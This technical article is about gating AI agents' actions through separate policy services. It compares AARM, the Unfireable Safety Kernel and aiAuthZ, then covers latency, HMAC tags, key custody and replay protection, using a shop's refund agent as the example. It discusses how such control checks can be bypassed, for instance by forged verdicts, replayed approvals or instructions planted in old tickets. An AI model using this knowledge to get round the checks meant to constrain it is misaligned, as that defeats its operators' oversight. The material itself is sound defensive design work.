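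AARM describes two further architectures for more specialised situations. The first monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It is the hardest of the four to bypass and can block connections to a forbidden address, but it can't normally tell a $40 refund from a $4,000 one inside encrypted traffic, so Errico recommends it only as a backstop. The second is for agents that run on a vendor's infrastructure. The vendor calls the customer's policy service before each action, and the customer has to trust the vendor to wait for the answer and obey it.

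### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Seth Dobrin and Lukasz Chmiel of ARYA Labs published the Unfireable Safety Kernel in June 2026. They first built it to govern one of their AI systems, which proposes and applies changes to its own components, and then generalised it to other agents.

The kernel is a service that receives authorisation requests over HTTP. It communicates with its policy sidecar, a Python program, over a Unix socket, which connects processes on the same machine. The log is a third service, which an operator can deploy separately. Four layers of enforcement sit between the agent and its actions, and any of them can block an action. A background program checks that the running kernel matches the release the operator signed, and looks for permitted actions that skipped an expected layer.

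The kernel began as a Python program, which Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote in Rust. Rust's compiler rules out most of the memory errors that let an attacker corrupt a running program. This helps protect the request-reading code, which an attacker can still reach.

In the shop, the kernel would receive a description of the refund and compare it with what the operator has authorised. It doesn't filter text, and its developers deliberately keep its policy simple. They suggest that it could call richer evaluators, such as Galileo's, when making a decision. The two would complement each other, but the connection is a proposal and would need work on both sides.

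In their threat model, the agent's process is untrusted but the machine it runs on is trusted. If the kernel ran on that machine, an attacker who gained full control of the machine would also control the kernel.

### aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Sai Varun Kodathala, SportsVision AI, July 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different host from the agent and treats the agent's whole host as untrusted. The policy, the users' keys and the stored secrets are on the gateway's side, and the agent has no credentials for reading or changing them. An attacker with full control of the agent's machine would still have to break into a second machine to raise the refund limit.

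The gateway receives user messages and tool calls by separate paths. Each user message arrives with a signature that identifies the sender, and the gateway records that person as the session's active user. When the agent's runtime later submits a tool call, over MCP or ordinary HTTP, it cites the message it is acting on. The gateway therefore identifies the requester from the user's signature and doesn't have to rely on the host application's claim. By default, it returns a verdict and leaves the runtime to carry out the action. An optional component forwards permitted calls itself.

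The gateway's policy check first determines whether the user's role may use the tool. The supplied configuration denies any tool that the policy doesn't mention. The gateway then compares the call's arguments with lists of permitted or forbidden file paths, web addresses and message recipients, and checks the size of written data against a maximum. Finally, it counts calls against a limit for each tool. Administrators set the policy for a workspace or for an individual user, and the user's policy takes precedence.

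These rules limit how often an agent calls a tool, but the paper describes no rule on amounts of money, so the shop would have to add its $50 limit and $200 daily total. The gateway receives the customer's message but doesn't use the text to judge what she wanted. It would therefore allow the refund to the customer who had only asked about her parcel, if her role and the arguments were acceptable.

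### How long a call takes

Published figures for the delay range from a few microseconds to half a second, largely because they measure different things. In the table, the 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish.

| Source | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Under 0.1 ms | Evaluating the policy |
| Microsoft | 1–10 ms | A network round trip in a distributed deployment |
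| *aiAuthZ* | 0.006–0.030 ms | Evaluating the policy, with no transport time reported |
| Open Agent Passport, cited in *aiAuthZ* | 53 ms (median) | A decision that uses a policy registry in the cloud |
| Dobrin and Chmiel | 496.9 ms (99th percentile) | Requests to the kernel in a test at concurrency 20 |
| Dobrin and Chmiel | Within 10 ms (99th percentile) | An end-to-end test on the production host |

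Microsoft says that when a toolkit runs inside a single agent, the only overhead is the time it takes to evaluate the policy. When two agents communicate through the toolkit over a network, it should add 5 to 50 ms per exchange, mostly for cryptography and transport.

A real call in the *aiAuthZ* design would take longer than the reported 0.03 ms, because the gateway is on another host and the call has to travel there and back. The paper first describes the timed work as a local policy evaluation, but later adds two encrypted database writes. Two writes that waited for a disk would normally take longer than 0.03 ms, so the figure probably covers less than a complete decision.

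*aiAuthZ* compares its time with the 53 ms of the Open Agent Passport, another system for authorising agents' actions. Kodathala took the 53 ms from that system's publication rather than measuring it. *aiAuthZ* appears more than a thousand times faster, but the comparison is between a local calculation and a remote lookup. If *aiAuthZ* needed a network trip, which Microsoft estimates at 1 to 10 ms, the trip would take far longer than the decision, and the advantage would shrink to roughly five to fifty times.

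Dobrin and Chmiel's two results differ by a factor of about fifty. The slower one comes from a comparison of the Rust kernel with its Python predecessor, which took 920 ms under the same conditions, and shows that the rewrite didn't make the slowest requests slower. Dobrin and Chmiel don't separate the time spent evaluating a request from the time spent waiting behind others, and waiting may explain much of the half second. The faster result comes from a release test that the kernel had to pass on its production host, and they don't state how many requests it handled at once. They also report that the Rust version's performance worsened in a brief test at concurrency 100, and they leave its behaviour under sustained load to future work. A shop with a few refunds a minute might see times close to the faster result, but a company that sends every agent's actions through one kernel can't assume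 it will.

Some checks are slow wherever they run. Errico estimates that the embedding step in the semantic-distance check adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with less than a millisecond for a fixed rule. A few milliseconds of transport make little difference to a check that slow.

A model call usually takes much longer than a policy call. In Kodathala's tests, a single model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. A 10 ms policy call adds less than 1% to the fastest model call, and six add about 5%. A half-second policy call would add almost half. Delay is therefore a weak reason for the shop to keep its refund rules in a library, as long as the separate service stays near 10 ms when the shop is busy.

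## Authenticating the messages

When the refund rules run in a separate decision point, the SDK sends the $40 refund request as one message and receives the verdict as another. The decision point must check that the request came from the shop's application and that nobody altered it on the way. The SDK must likewise check that the verdict came from the decision point unaltered. The protocol below, simplified for illustration, protects each message with a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute.

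### A frame for the refund request

A connection usually delivers a stream of bytes with nothing to mark where one message ends and the next begins. The two programs therefore divide the stream into frames. A frame is one message with explicit boundaries and header fields. The refund request looks like this:

| Field | Size | Content for the $40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 bytes | 170, the number of bytes after this field |
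| Version | 1 byte | 1 |
| Type | 1 byte | 1 for a request (a verdict has 2) |
| Session identifier | 16 bytes | A random value for this connection |
| Sequence number | 8 bytes | 7, for the seventh request in the session |
| Timestamp | 8 bytes | The time of sending, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| Payload | Varies | 104 bytes that describe the refund |
| Tag | 32 bytes | An HMAC-SHA256 tag over everything above |

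The fixed fields take up 70 bytes, so the whole frame has 174. The payload is in JSON, a common text format for named values:

```
{"action":"refund","agent":"support","amount":"40.00","card":"original","customer":"552","order":"1187"}
```

The decision point has to act on the length before it can check who sent the frame, so it should limit the lengths it accepts. Four bytes can express a length of more than four billion, and a program that reserved that much memory on request would be easy to crash. Refund requests are small, so the decision point can refuse any length above 65,536. It should also refuse any length below 66, the size of the remaining fixed fields alone. Otherwise, code that subtracts 66 to find the payload's size may get a negative or enormous number. A time limit on reading the rest of the frame keeps the decision point from waiting indefinitely for a message that the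 sender never finishes.

Both programs must also use the same definition of the length and the same byte order. In this protocol, a length of 170 is sent as the bytes 00 00 00 AA in hexadecimal. A program that read those bytes in the opposite order would get a frame length of 2.85 billion bytes.

The version lets the shop change the format later, and a receiver should reject a version it doesn't support. The type distinguishes requests from verdicts. Both sides agree on a new session identifier when the connection opens, and a decision point that serves several applications can use it to find the right key. The sequence number and timestamp help the receiver detect a repeated frame.

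The receiver must have only one way to read the bytes. If a design joined the customer number to the order number with nothing between them, customer 552 with order 1187 and customer 55 with order 21187 would both become 5521187. The two requests would have the same tag, so the receiver couldn't use it to determine which one the sender meant. Fixed-size header fields and quoted values in the payload prevent this.

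JSON can be ambiguous because an object can contain the same name twice. If a payload has two "amount" entries, one program might use the first and another the last, so the decision point could approve $40 while the program that makes the payment reads a different figure. The decision point should refuse any payload with a repeated name, a name it doesn't recognise, or extra text after the closing brace.

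### Computing and checking the tag

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint, which for SHA-256 is 32 bytes long. Finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. But a hash alone doesn't show who made a message, because anyone who changes the refund can compute a new hash. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specify how to combine a hash function with a secret key:

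```
tag = H( (K₀ ⊕ opad) || H( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) || message ) )
```

*H* is the hash function, and || joins two strings of bytes. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. *K₀* is the key, extended with zeros to the block size of the hash function, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. The constants *ipad* and *opad* are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5C, each repeated 64 times.

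For the refund, the message is the 142 bytes of the frame that come before the tag. The SDK computes the tag as follows:

1. It extends its 32-byte key with 32 zero bytes.
2. It combines the extended key with *ipad*, appends the 142 bytes and hashes the result.
3. It combines the extended key with *opad*, appends the hash from the previous step and hashes again.

The decision point has the same key. It repeats the calculation on the bytes it received and compares its result with the tag in the frame. If someone without the key has changed the amount, the type or any other field, the two tags won't match.

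Putting the key in front of the message and hashing once with SHA-256 is unsafe, because someone who sees one valid tag can compute another for the same message with extra data on the end, without knowing the key. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain that HMAC's outer hash prevents this length-extension attack. They rate HMAC with SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against forgery, meaning that an attacker would need roughly 2¹²⁸ computations.

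Some protocols save space by sending only part of the tag. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend keeping at least half of the hash output and never less than 80 bits, so 16 bytes would be enough here. Sönmez Turan and Brandão permit tags as short as 32 bits, but they require a limit on failed checks for any shortened tag, because an attacker who can make 2ᵗ guesses at a tag of λ bits succeeds with probability 2ᵗ⁻λ. In their example, a system with 64-bit tags must stop using the key after about 17 million failures to keep that probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Shortening the tag would save the shop only 16 bytes per refund, so it should send the full tag.

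An ordinary comparison of the two tags may stop at the first byte that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes match. An attacker who can measure the difference may be able to work out a valid tag one byte at a time. Python's *hmac* documentation recommends `compare_digest` instead of `==` to reduce this risk. Dobrin and Chmiel take the same precaution when their kernel checks a caller's API key, a secret that identifies the caller. Their comparison returns early only when the lengths differ, since the length isn't secret.

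The tag covers the bytes exactly as they arrived, so the decision point can check it before parsing the JSON. An attacker who can reach the connection but doesn't have the key can't exploit a bug in the parser, although a compromised host application still can because it has the key.

The key should be 32 random bytes. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require at least 16 bytes (128 bits), while Krawczyk and colleagues strongly discourage any key shorter than the hash output. They also advise replacing keys periodically, which limits the damage if one leaks unnoticed.

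HMAC takes little time on messages this short. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and this request needs six block operations. Two of them depend only on the key, so the SDK can do them once and save the results, which removes a third of the work. Krawczyk and colleagues warn that the saved results need the same protection as the key.

Requests and verdicts should have separate keys. If both directions used one key, an attacker without it could send the SDK's own request back to the SDK with a valid tag. An SDK that checks the type field will detect that the frame isn't a verdict, but separate keys protect the shop even if a developer forgets that check. They also fit a rule in the draft by Sönmez Turan and Brandão that a key for authenticating messages must have no other purpose.

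If a developer creates the second key by adding a zero byte to the end of a short first key, both keys will produce the same tag for every message, because HMAC extends short keys with zero bytes. Generating two random keys avoids the problem.

### Encoding the request the same way everywhere

The decision point doesn't need to know how the SDK formats JSON in order to check a tag on the original bytes. Formatting becomes a problem when a program has only the values and has to rebuild the bytes. A payment program might do this to confirm that a verdict applies to the refund it is about to make. These two texts contain the same values but have different hashes:

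```
{"order":"1187","amount":"40.00"}
{ "amount": "40.00", "order": "1187" }
```

A canonical encoding represents each set of values in exactly one way. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON. It removes spaces between items, sorts property names, forbids repeated names within an object and encodes the text in UTF-8. Items in a list keep their order because reordering them could change the meaning. The scheme is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but several open-source libraries implement it.

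Numbers are the most awkward part. The scheme writes them as JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. JavaScript also stores ordinary numbers in a format that can't represent every integer above about nine quadrillion exactly. If the shop used order numbers that large, two different ones could round to the same value.

Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to write such numbers as quoted strings. They treat money the same way because rounding can alter decimal amounts, so the refund payload has "40.00" in quotation marks. The shop still has to specify the format, since "40", "40.0" and "40.00" are different strings with different hashes.

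Some JSON libraries automatically alter quoted values. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a program reads "055" as a number and writes it back as "55", and it adds milliseconds to a time that had none. An order number with a leading zero could change in the same way, making a genuine verdict appear to be for another order. Names can also cause problems, because some accented letters have two encodings that look identical on screen. The scheme leaves these encodings unchanged, so every program that handles the text must do the same.

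*aiAuthZ*, the gateway on a separate host, also uses canonical JSON. According to the paper, its encoding sorts the names and removes whitespace. Those steps would not be enough for a payload with amounts written as numbers, because Python's standard encoder writes 40.0 where JavaScript's writes 40. An SDK in one language and a decision point in the other would then compute different hashes.

Comparing both programs' output is a good way to find such differences. When Dobrin and Chmiel rewrote their kernel in Rust, they ran 1,000 generated requests through the old and new versions and compared the signed results byte by byte. They fixed the clock and the random values for the test and excluded four fields that legitimately vary, such as the time of issue. All 1,000 results matched.

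The shop can often avoid the problem by keeping the original bytes and passing them on with the verdict, so that the receiving program can hash them directly. This is less fragile than canonical encoding, which works only if every library follows every rule. Canonical encoding is still useful where a program stores the refund as database fields and discards the original text.

The tag's position also affects the order of the checks. Rundgren and colleagues describe signatures stored inside the JSON, so the receiver has to parse the text to find the signature. They require the receiver to check the format and content before verifying the signature, and to abandon the operation if any step fails. In the shop's frame, the tag is outside the JSON at a known position, so the receiver can verify it before parsing the JSON.

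### Tying the verdict to its request

A tag on the verdict shows that it came from someone with the verdict key, but not which refund it is about. Suppose the SDK is waiting for two verdicts, one on the $40 refund and one on a $400 refund for order 1190. If a bug or an attacker swapped them, the SDK might apply an authentic "allow" to the wrong order.

The decision point can prevent this by including a hash of the request in the verdict:

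```
{"decision":"allow","obligations":["email-receipt"],"request":"(SHA-256 hash of the request)"}
```

The hash covers the same 142 bytes as the request's tag. When the verdict arrives, the SDK checks the verdict's tag and then compares the hash with the hash of the request it sent. An attacker who swapped the answers would have to change the hash, which would make the tag invalid. Finding a $400 request with the same SHA-256 hash as the $40 request is infeasible.

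The SDK could instead match answers to requests by sequence number. That works between two programs that keep accurate records, but a third program that never received the request would need the hash to check the request's content. If the SDK forwards the 142 bytes with the verdict, a payment program can hash them, compare the result with the hash in the verdict, and then read the refund amount and order number from those same bytes. It should ignore any other copy of these values that the SDK supplies.

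Hashing the header along with the payload also distinguishes two refund requests that are otherwise identical. If the customer is owed $40 twice, the second request has a different sequence number and so a different hash.

Dobrin and Chmiel use a related check, in which a fingerprint identifies the event their kernel is authorising. They tested altered fingerprints and one that belonged to a different software module, and the system rejected all of them. A signed verdict also failed verification when they changed the decision inside it.

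### Other ways to authenticate the two programs

The shop may not need HMAC. When both programs run on one machine, the operating system can often identify them without a key. If they communicate over a Unix socket, each can look up the user account the other is running under. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)* describes the result as reliable because a process can influence it only by connecting or listening under a different account. The decision point can accept connections only from the application's account, and the SDK can check that it has reached the real decision point.

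However, these credentials describe the other process at an earlier moment. Tikhonov (2023) proposed correcting the Linux manual to say that a server's credentials may date from when it started to listen. If the decision point starts listening as the superuser and then switches to its own account, the SDK will receive the superuser's credentials. An SDK that expects the decision point's account would then refuse a genuine connection, and a developer might respond by removing the check. It is better to switch accounts before listening.

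An account also doesn't identify a particular program, so the decision point can't distinguish two programs running under the application's account. Linux man-pages' *SO_PEERSEC(2const)* documents a Linux option that provides more detail. It returns the other socket's security context, a label that systems such as SELinux attach to programs and files. Arch Linux's *SO_PEERSEC(2const)* confirms that the option works on local sockets. An administrator can therefore give two programs different labels even if they share an account. But a malicious package inside the host application still has the application's account and label.

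HMAC adds little on a direct local socket between processes running under different accounts. The operating system carries the bytes between them, so an attacker would normally need control of one of the processes or the operating system to alter the bytes, and could then read the key too. HMAC is more useful when the processes communicate through a network port on the same machine, because other accounts may be able to connect to that port. The same applies to a sidecar that uses the pod's internal network, as in mosiddi's deployment of Microsoft's toolkit.

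Machines usually authenticate each other with mutual TLS. TLS, the protocol that protects secure websites, encrypts a connection and detects changes to the data. The server proves its identity with a certificate and a private key. In mutual TLS the client does the same, so the decision point knows which application has connected. Dobrin and Chmiel include two tests of certificate checking for their kernel. A connection that tried to bypass the check failed, and one with the right certificate authority succeeded.

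TLS also hides the contents, which HMAC doesn't do. Anyone who can observe the shop's frames can read the customer and order numbers in them, so frames that cross a network need encryption even if they have tags.

If the SDK connects directly to the decision point over mutual TLS, a separate HMAC tag is again mostly redundant. But TLS protects only one connection, and many companies end that connection at a load balancer, which decrypts each message and forwards it. A compromised load balancer could change $400 to $40 before the decision point reads the request. An HMAC tag from the SDK would let the decision point detect the change, as long as the load balancer doesn't have the key. The tag also stays with a message that waits in a queue or that the shop stores.

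A public-key signature uses a private key to sign and a different, public key to verify. Anyone may have the public key, because it can't create signatures. With HMAC, everyone who can check a tag can also produce one. Sönmez Turan and Brandão note that the assurance from an HMAC tag therefore doesn't transfer to third parties. If the shop and the company that operates its decision point disagreed about a verdict, an outsider couldn't tell from the tag which of them had produced the tag.

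Dobrin and Chmiel sign their kernel's verdicts with Ed25519, a widely used signature method. Its signatures are 64 bytes long, so the shop's frame would grow by 32 bytes. HMAC is faster, but an Ed25519 signature usually takes well under a millisecond on a modern processor.

| Method | What the receiver learns | When it is enough | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer credentials | The account at the other end of a local socket | Both programs are on one machine under different accounts | Doesn't work across machines or identify code within a process |
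| Mutual TLS | Who holds the private key at the other end of the connection | The two programs connect directly across a network | Protection ends where the TLS connection ends |
| HMAC | Someone with the shared key made this message | Messages pass through other components, and both key holders may create them | Anyone who can check a tag can forge one |
| Public-key signature | Someone with the private key made this message | A program must check messages without being able to create them | The shop has to distribute the right public key |

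### Who holds the keys

The malicious package from the earlier example runs inside the host application, where the SDK keeps its key. It can copy the key or call the SDK's signing function, so it can send a correctly signed request for any refund. The decision point will still refuse a $400 refund under its own rules. But the package can also attach a valid tag to false statements about the customer or the order.

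A tag also can't make the application obey an authentic denial if the enforcement point is part of the SDK. The SDK's tags protect the shop from someone who can interfere with the connection but hasn't taken over the application. For the shop's support agent, that kind of attack may well be less likely than a takeover of the application.

To protect against the application itself, the shop has to stop it from making payments directly. Suppose the shop moves the credentials for the payment service to an executor, a separate program that pays only when it receives an "allow". The SDK collects the verdict and passes it to the executor with the request. The host application can no longer pay on its own, so the remaining danger is a forged verdict.

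If the SDK and the executor check verdicts with the same HMAC key, hostile code in the application can forge a verdict. It can write its own "allow" for $4,000, add the hash of a matching request and compute a valid tag. The executor can't distinguish this verdict from a real one. Using a separate key for each direction doesn't help, because the SDK needs the verdict key to check the answers it receives.

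The decision point signs each verdict with a private key, and the SDK and the executor have only the public key. Hostile code in the application can therefore read, delay or discard a verdict, but it can't forge one.

The shop can also solve it with HMAC by giving the decision point and the executor a key that the SDK doesn't have. The decision point then computes two tags for each verdict, one for the SDK and one for the executor. The SDK passes on the executor's tag but can't check it. The executor could forge verdicts with this key, but that wouldn't let it do anything new, since it can already make payments.

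This second arrangement becomes awkward as the shop adds executors. If the executors for refunds and email share a key, a compromised email executor could forge refund verdicts. To prevent this, each executor would need its own key, and the decision point would have to store them all. With signatures, every executor can use the same public key, as long as each verdict names the action it permits. The shop should probably choose signatures once it has more than one or two executors.

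| Key | Who holds it | What a compromised host application can do |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC key for requests | SDK and decision point | Sign any request |
| HMAC key for verdicts to the SDK | SDK and decision point | Forge verdicts for any program that accepts this key |
| HMAC key for the executor | Decision point and executor | Pass on or withhold verdicts |
| Private signing key | Decision point only | Pass on or withhold verdicts |

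The executor also needs the right public key. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel supplies its public key on request, but if the executor fetched the key through the host application, hostile code could substitute its own key and sign verdicts that the executor would accept. The shop's deployment system should install the kernel's public key on the executor, or the executor should fetch it over a connection it has authenticated independently.

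Each application should have its own request key as well. If the shop's warehouse software and its support agent shared one, an attacker who compromised either could send requests as the other. Separate keys also let the shop cut off a compromised application without interrupting the rest.

### Signing the customer's message

*aiAuthZ* uses HMAC-SHA256 on a different link. The signature in *aiAuthZ* covers the user's message to the agent, before the model has proposed any action. (Kodathala calls the tag a signature, although it uses a shared key.) The software that sends the message computes the tag from five fields:

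- the user's identifier
- the session identifier
- the SHA-256 hash of the message text
- a random nonce, which the gateway accepts only once
- the time, as a Unix timestamp

Each user has a separate secret key, which the gateway's operator issues at enrolment and the gateway stores in encrypted form.

In the shop, the tag would cover "my lamp arrived cracked" and identify customer 552 as the sender. If an attacker claimed to be that customer, the gateway would reject the message because the attacker doesn't have the customer's key. Text in an old support ticket couldn't change the sender's identity either, whatever instructions to the model it contained.

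The customer's tag doesn't cover the refund. The agent's runtime submits the refund later as a tool call and authenticates with a service token, a secret that identifies the runtime and never a user. Kodathala assumes that transport security protects this connection. A compromised runtime could therefore wait for the genuine complaint about the lamp and attach a different refund to it. The gateway could confirm that customer 552 had recently sent a message, but only its policy would limit what the runtime could do in the customer's name.

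The protection also depends on where the shop stores the customers' keys. An online shop would need its app or website to keep a key on each customer's device, which is more than most shops do. If the shop's web server signed messages for its customers, the tag would show only that the message came through the web server. That could still be useful if the agent runs elsewhere, but if the agent and the web server share an account, hostile code in the agent could sign messages as any customer.

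The gateway has each user's key, so it could create a user's tag itself. Kodathala acknowledges that the records can therefore prove a message's origin to the gateway's operator but not to an outsider who distrusts the operator. Where that matters, he suggests that users sign messages with private keys, though this requires more key management and slows messages. If a customer denied asking for a refund, the shop would need such a signature to prove the request came from the customer.

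## Preventing replayed requests and reused approvals

A copy of a message carries the same valid tag as the original. Someone who records the shop's $40 refund request can send it again a minute later without knowing any key. A genuine approval can also do harm if a program attaches it to a different refund. The shop has to prevent three kinds of misuse:

| Misuse | With the $40 refund | Component that can detect it |
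|---|---|---|
| An old request sent again | Someone resends the frame for order 1187, and the decision point approves a second $40 refund | The decision point |
| An old allow verdict presented again | The host application gives the executor the same request and verdict twice, and the executor pays $80 | The executor |
| A valid approval applied to changed arguments | The host application attaches the $40 verdict to a $400 request for order 1190 | The executor |

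A compromised host application has the key for requests, so it can write new ones instead of replaying old ones. Replay checks on requests therefore protect the shop mainly from outsiders who can reach the connection. The application can't forge verdicts that the decision point signs, but if the executor accepted the same verdict repeatedly, the application could collect $40 each time. The decision point wouldn't be involved in the later payments, so its daily total for the customer would stay at $40.

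Cryptography alone can't detect a reused request or approval. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), an agent gives a mathematical proof that its plan satisfies the policy, without revealing its private attributes. A gateway can verify the proof without storing anything, but it has to maintain a record to detect that the same proof has arrived twice. The methods below differ mostly in how much the receiver has to store.

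### Sequence numbers

The shop's frame contains a session identifier and a sequence number, and the tag covers both. If the SDK sends its requests in order over one connection, the decision point needs to store only the last number it accepted in each session. For a frame with sequence number *s*:

```
if the tag is invalid: reject
if s is not last + 1: reject
last = s
accept
```

The refund request is number 7, so the decision point accepts it when *last* is 6. When a copy arrives, the decision point by then accepts only number 8, so it rejects the copy. A copy sent in a later session fails too, because it has the old session identifier. The decision point should generate at least part of each session's identifier, because if the SDK chose all of it, an attacker could replay a whole recorded session from the opening message.

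Strict numbering fails when messages arrive out of order, as they may if they pass through a queue or travel over several routes. If number 8 arrives before number 7, the decision point rejects a genuine message. A sliding window allows some messages to arrive out of order. The internet standard *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005, RFC 4303) describes one for encrypted network packets.

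The receiver remembers the highest number it has authenticated, *WT*, and which of the most recent *W* numbers it has seen. IETF's *IPsec Anti-Replay Algorithm without Bit Shifting* gives the bottom of the window as *WB = WT − W + 1*. The check looks like this:

```
if s < WB: reject
if s <= WT and seen[s]: reject
if the tag is invalid: reject
if s > WT: move the window so that WT = s
seen[s] = true
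accept
```

If the window holds 64 numbers and the highest so far is 100, the window runs from 37 to 100. The decision point rejects number 36 because it no longer has a record of whether that number has already arrived. It accepts number 98 if that number is new. When number 103 arrives, the window moves to 40 to 103. The record takes one bit per number, so this window needs 64 bits.

The decision point must verify a frame's tag before moving the window. Otherwise, someone without the key could send a forged frame numbered one million, and the decision point would reject every genuine request as too old. Oryx Embedded publishes code that follows this order. It immediately rejects frames whose numbers fall to the left of the window and sends those to the right on to the integrity check.

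Neither method limits a message's age. An attacker can hold back request 7 and deliver it an hour later. The decision point will treat it as new if the session is still open and the number is still acceptable. The frame's timestamp lets the decision point reject the late request.

If the SDK connects directly to the decision point over TLS, TLS rejects repeated data within a connection. The exception is early data, an optional feature of TLS 1.3 that lets a returning client send a request before connection setup finishes. An attacker may be able to replay early data, so the shop should turn it off for refund requests.

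### A nonce with a timestamp

Sequence numbers work well when one receiver keeps track of each session. If a load balancer may send any request to any copy of the decision point, a nonce and a timestamp in each message are often easier to use. The shop's frame doesn't need another field, because the combination of session identifier and sequence number never repeats and can serve as the nonce.

```
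if the timestamp is more than 300 seconds from the server's clock: reject
if the tag is invalid: reject
if the nonce is already in the store: reject
store the nonce until timestamp + 300 seconds
accept
```

The timestamp lets the decision point delete old nonces. Without it, the decision point would have to store every nonce for as long as the key was in use. The decision point also needs the nonce because a copy sent ten seconds later still has an acceptable timestamp.

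Using the timestamp itself as the nonce causes false alarms, because separate requests can share a timestamp. Two customers' refunds, for example, could easily fall in the same millisecond. Kerberos, a protocol for logging in to services on a network, identifies messages partly by when they were sent. K5Wiki's *replay cache collision avoidance* quotes a warning from the Kerberos standard that if a client sends several requests with the same timestamp, the server will reject all but one as replays.

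A request can stay valid for longer than 300 seconds after it arrives. If the application's clock is 300 seconds fast, a request that arrives at 12:00:00 bears the time 12:05:00, and the decision point will accept that timestamp until 12:10:00. The nonce may therefore have to stay in the store for 600 seconds. At an assumed rate of 50 requests a second, the store needs room for

```
600 seconds × 50 requests per second = 30,000 nonces
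```

Each nonce is 24 bytes long, so the values alone take up 720 kB. If all the clocks are accurate, the decision point can delete each nonce after 300 seconds and will hold about 15,000 at a time. A shop that handles five requests a minute would need to store at most 50. These amounts are so small that storage is a poor reason to omit replay protection.

Deleting every nonce 300 seconds after it arrives would be a common mistake. If a request's timestamp was 200 seconds ahead of the receiver's clock, the request would stay valid for 500 seconds after it arrived, and an attacker could replay it successfully during the last 200 seconds.

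Clock errors also cause outages. If the application's clock is six minutes slow, the decision point will reject all its requests. A wider window tolerates larger errors but gives an attacker more time to deliver a request that never arrived the first time. Machines that synchronise their clocks automatically usually agree to well within a second, so the shop could probably use a 30-second window and investigate any rejections.

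The decision point's own clock can be wrong too. Suppose it deletes the nonce for a request stamped 12:00 at 12:05, and an administrator then sets the clock back to 11:58. The decision point would now accept a replay of that request, because the timestamp is valid again and the nonce is gone. It can prevent this by storing the latest timestamp whose nonces it has deleted and rejecting any request with that timestamp or an earlier one.

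### Several copies of the decision point

Suppose the shop runs two copies of its decision point, called replicas, and an attacker sends the same request to both at once. Each replica checks a shared database for the nonce before the other has stored it, so both store the nonce and approve the refund. To prevent this, the replicas must check for the nonce and store it in one indivisible operation, known as an atomic insertion, so only one can succeed.

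*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a service that changes cloud infrastructure for AI agents and acts only on signed certificates. To prevent replays, the broker records each certificate in a PostgreSQL table shared by its three replicas. The table's primary key combines the certificate's identifier and nonce, so inserting the same pair a second time fails and the broker rejects the request. The median insertion takes 3.2 milliseconds.

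The broker inserts the nonce before it makes the change. If it inserted the nonce afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave the certificate usable again. Likewise, the shop's executor should record a verdict as used before it sends the payment.

A separate store for each replica provides weaker protection. *aiAuthZ* includes an in-process nonce store for single-node use and warns that a deployment with several processes and no shared store would accept replays. Halfrost's *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay* describes the same problem across data centres, where a globally consistent record is often impractical. With separate stores, an attacker can get the same message accepted once in each zone. A better design makes one zone responsible for each message and has the others reject it. The shop could do this by naming the responsible region in each request.

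A shared store can also lose nonces. If a database fails before copying its newest entries to its standby, the standby takes over without them. For payments, the shop should choose a database setting that confirms an insertion only after the standby has it too. If the replicas can't reach the store, they have to fail closed.

### Restarts

If the decision point keeps its nonces only in memory, a restart erases them. Every request it accepted in the last few minutes then looks new, and an attacker who can crash the decision point can choose when this happens.

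One remedy is to wait until all the old messages have expired. An early Kerberos standard, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, requires a server that has lost its record to reject all requests until the permitted clock difference has passed. TLS servers apply a similar rule to early data. A test in Mozilla's code, available on Searchfox, checks that a newly started server rejects early data until at least one window has passed. A TLS client loses little time because it can resend the data in the normal way. The shop, however, would have to refuse refunds for up to ten minutes, because a request sent just before the crash with a timestamp 300 seconds ahead would stay valid for 600 seconds.

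Changing the session keys at each start avoids the wait, because old requests then have invalid tags. The decision point can instead choose a new epoch number at each start and require it in every tagged request. The epoch must never repeat, so the decision point should generate it randomly or use a counter saved to disk. A decision point that loses its open sessions on restart already has this protection if it rejects frames from unknown sessions.

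If the executor loses its record of used verdicts, new session keys for requests won't stop it from accepting those verdicts again, because the decision point's signatures on them remain valid. The simplest solution is for the executor to keep the record on disk, which adds little overhead because payments are much rarer than network packets.

### An approval for one refund

An approval should identify exactly what it permits. The verdict described earlier already contains a hash of the request. It needs a few more fields:

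| Field | Value for the refund | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Request hash | SHA-256 of the request for $40 on order 1187 | Using the approval for another amount, order or card |
| Audience | The refund executor | Presenting it to another program that accepts the same signatures |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after the decision | Saving it for later |
| Policy version | 42 | Using it after the rules have changed |
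| Approval identifier | A random value | Using it twice |

The signature must cover all these fields. The executor checks them and then inserts the approval identifier into its database atomically.

The audience field matters when several programs accept the same credentials. MIT's *replay cache* explains that if two Kerberos services share a name, an attacker may be able to record a message for one and replay it to the other. In the shop, a store-credit executor that accepted the refund executor's verdicts could give the customer $40 in credit on top of the $40 refund. Separate databases of used approvals wouldn't prevent this, because the approval would be new to each database.

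Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel also puts an expiry time and a nonce in its authorisation tokens. They say that both the kernel and its log reject duplicates while a token is valid. Their test suite has two tests in this category, one for a token replayed after it expired and one for detecting a duplicate call.

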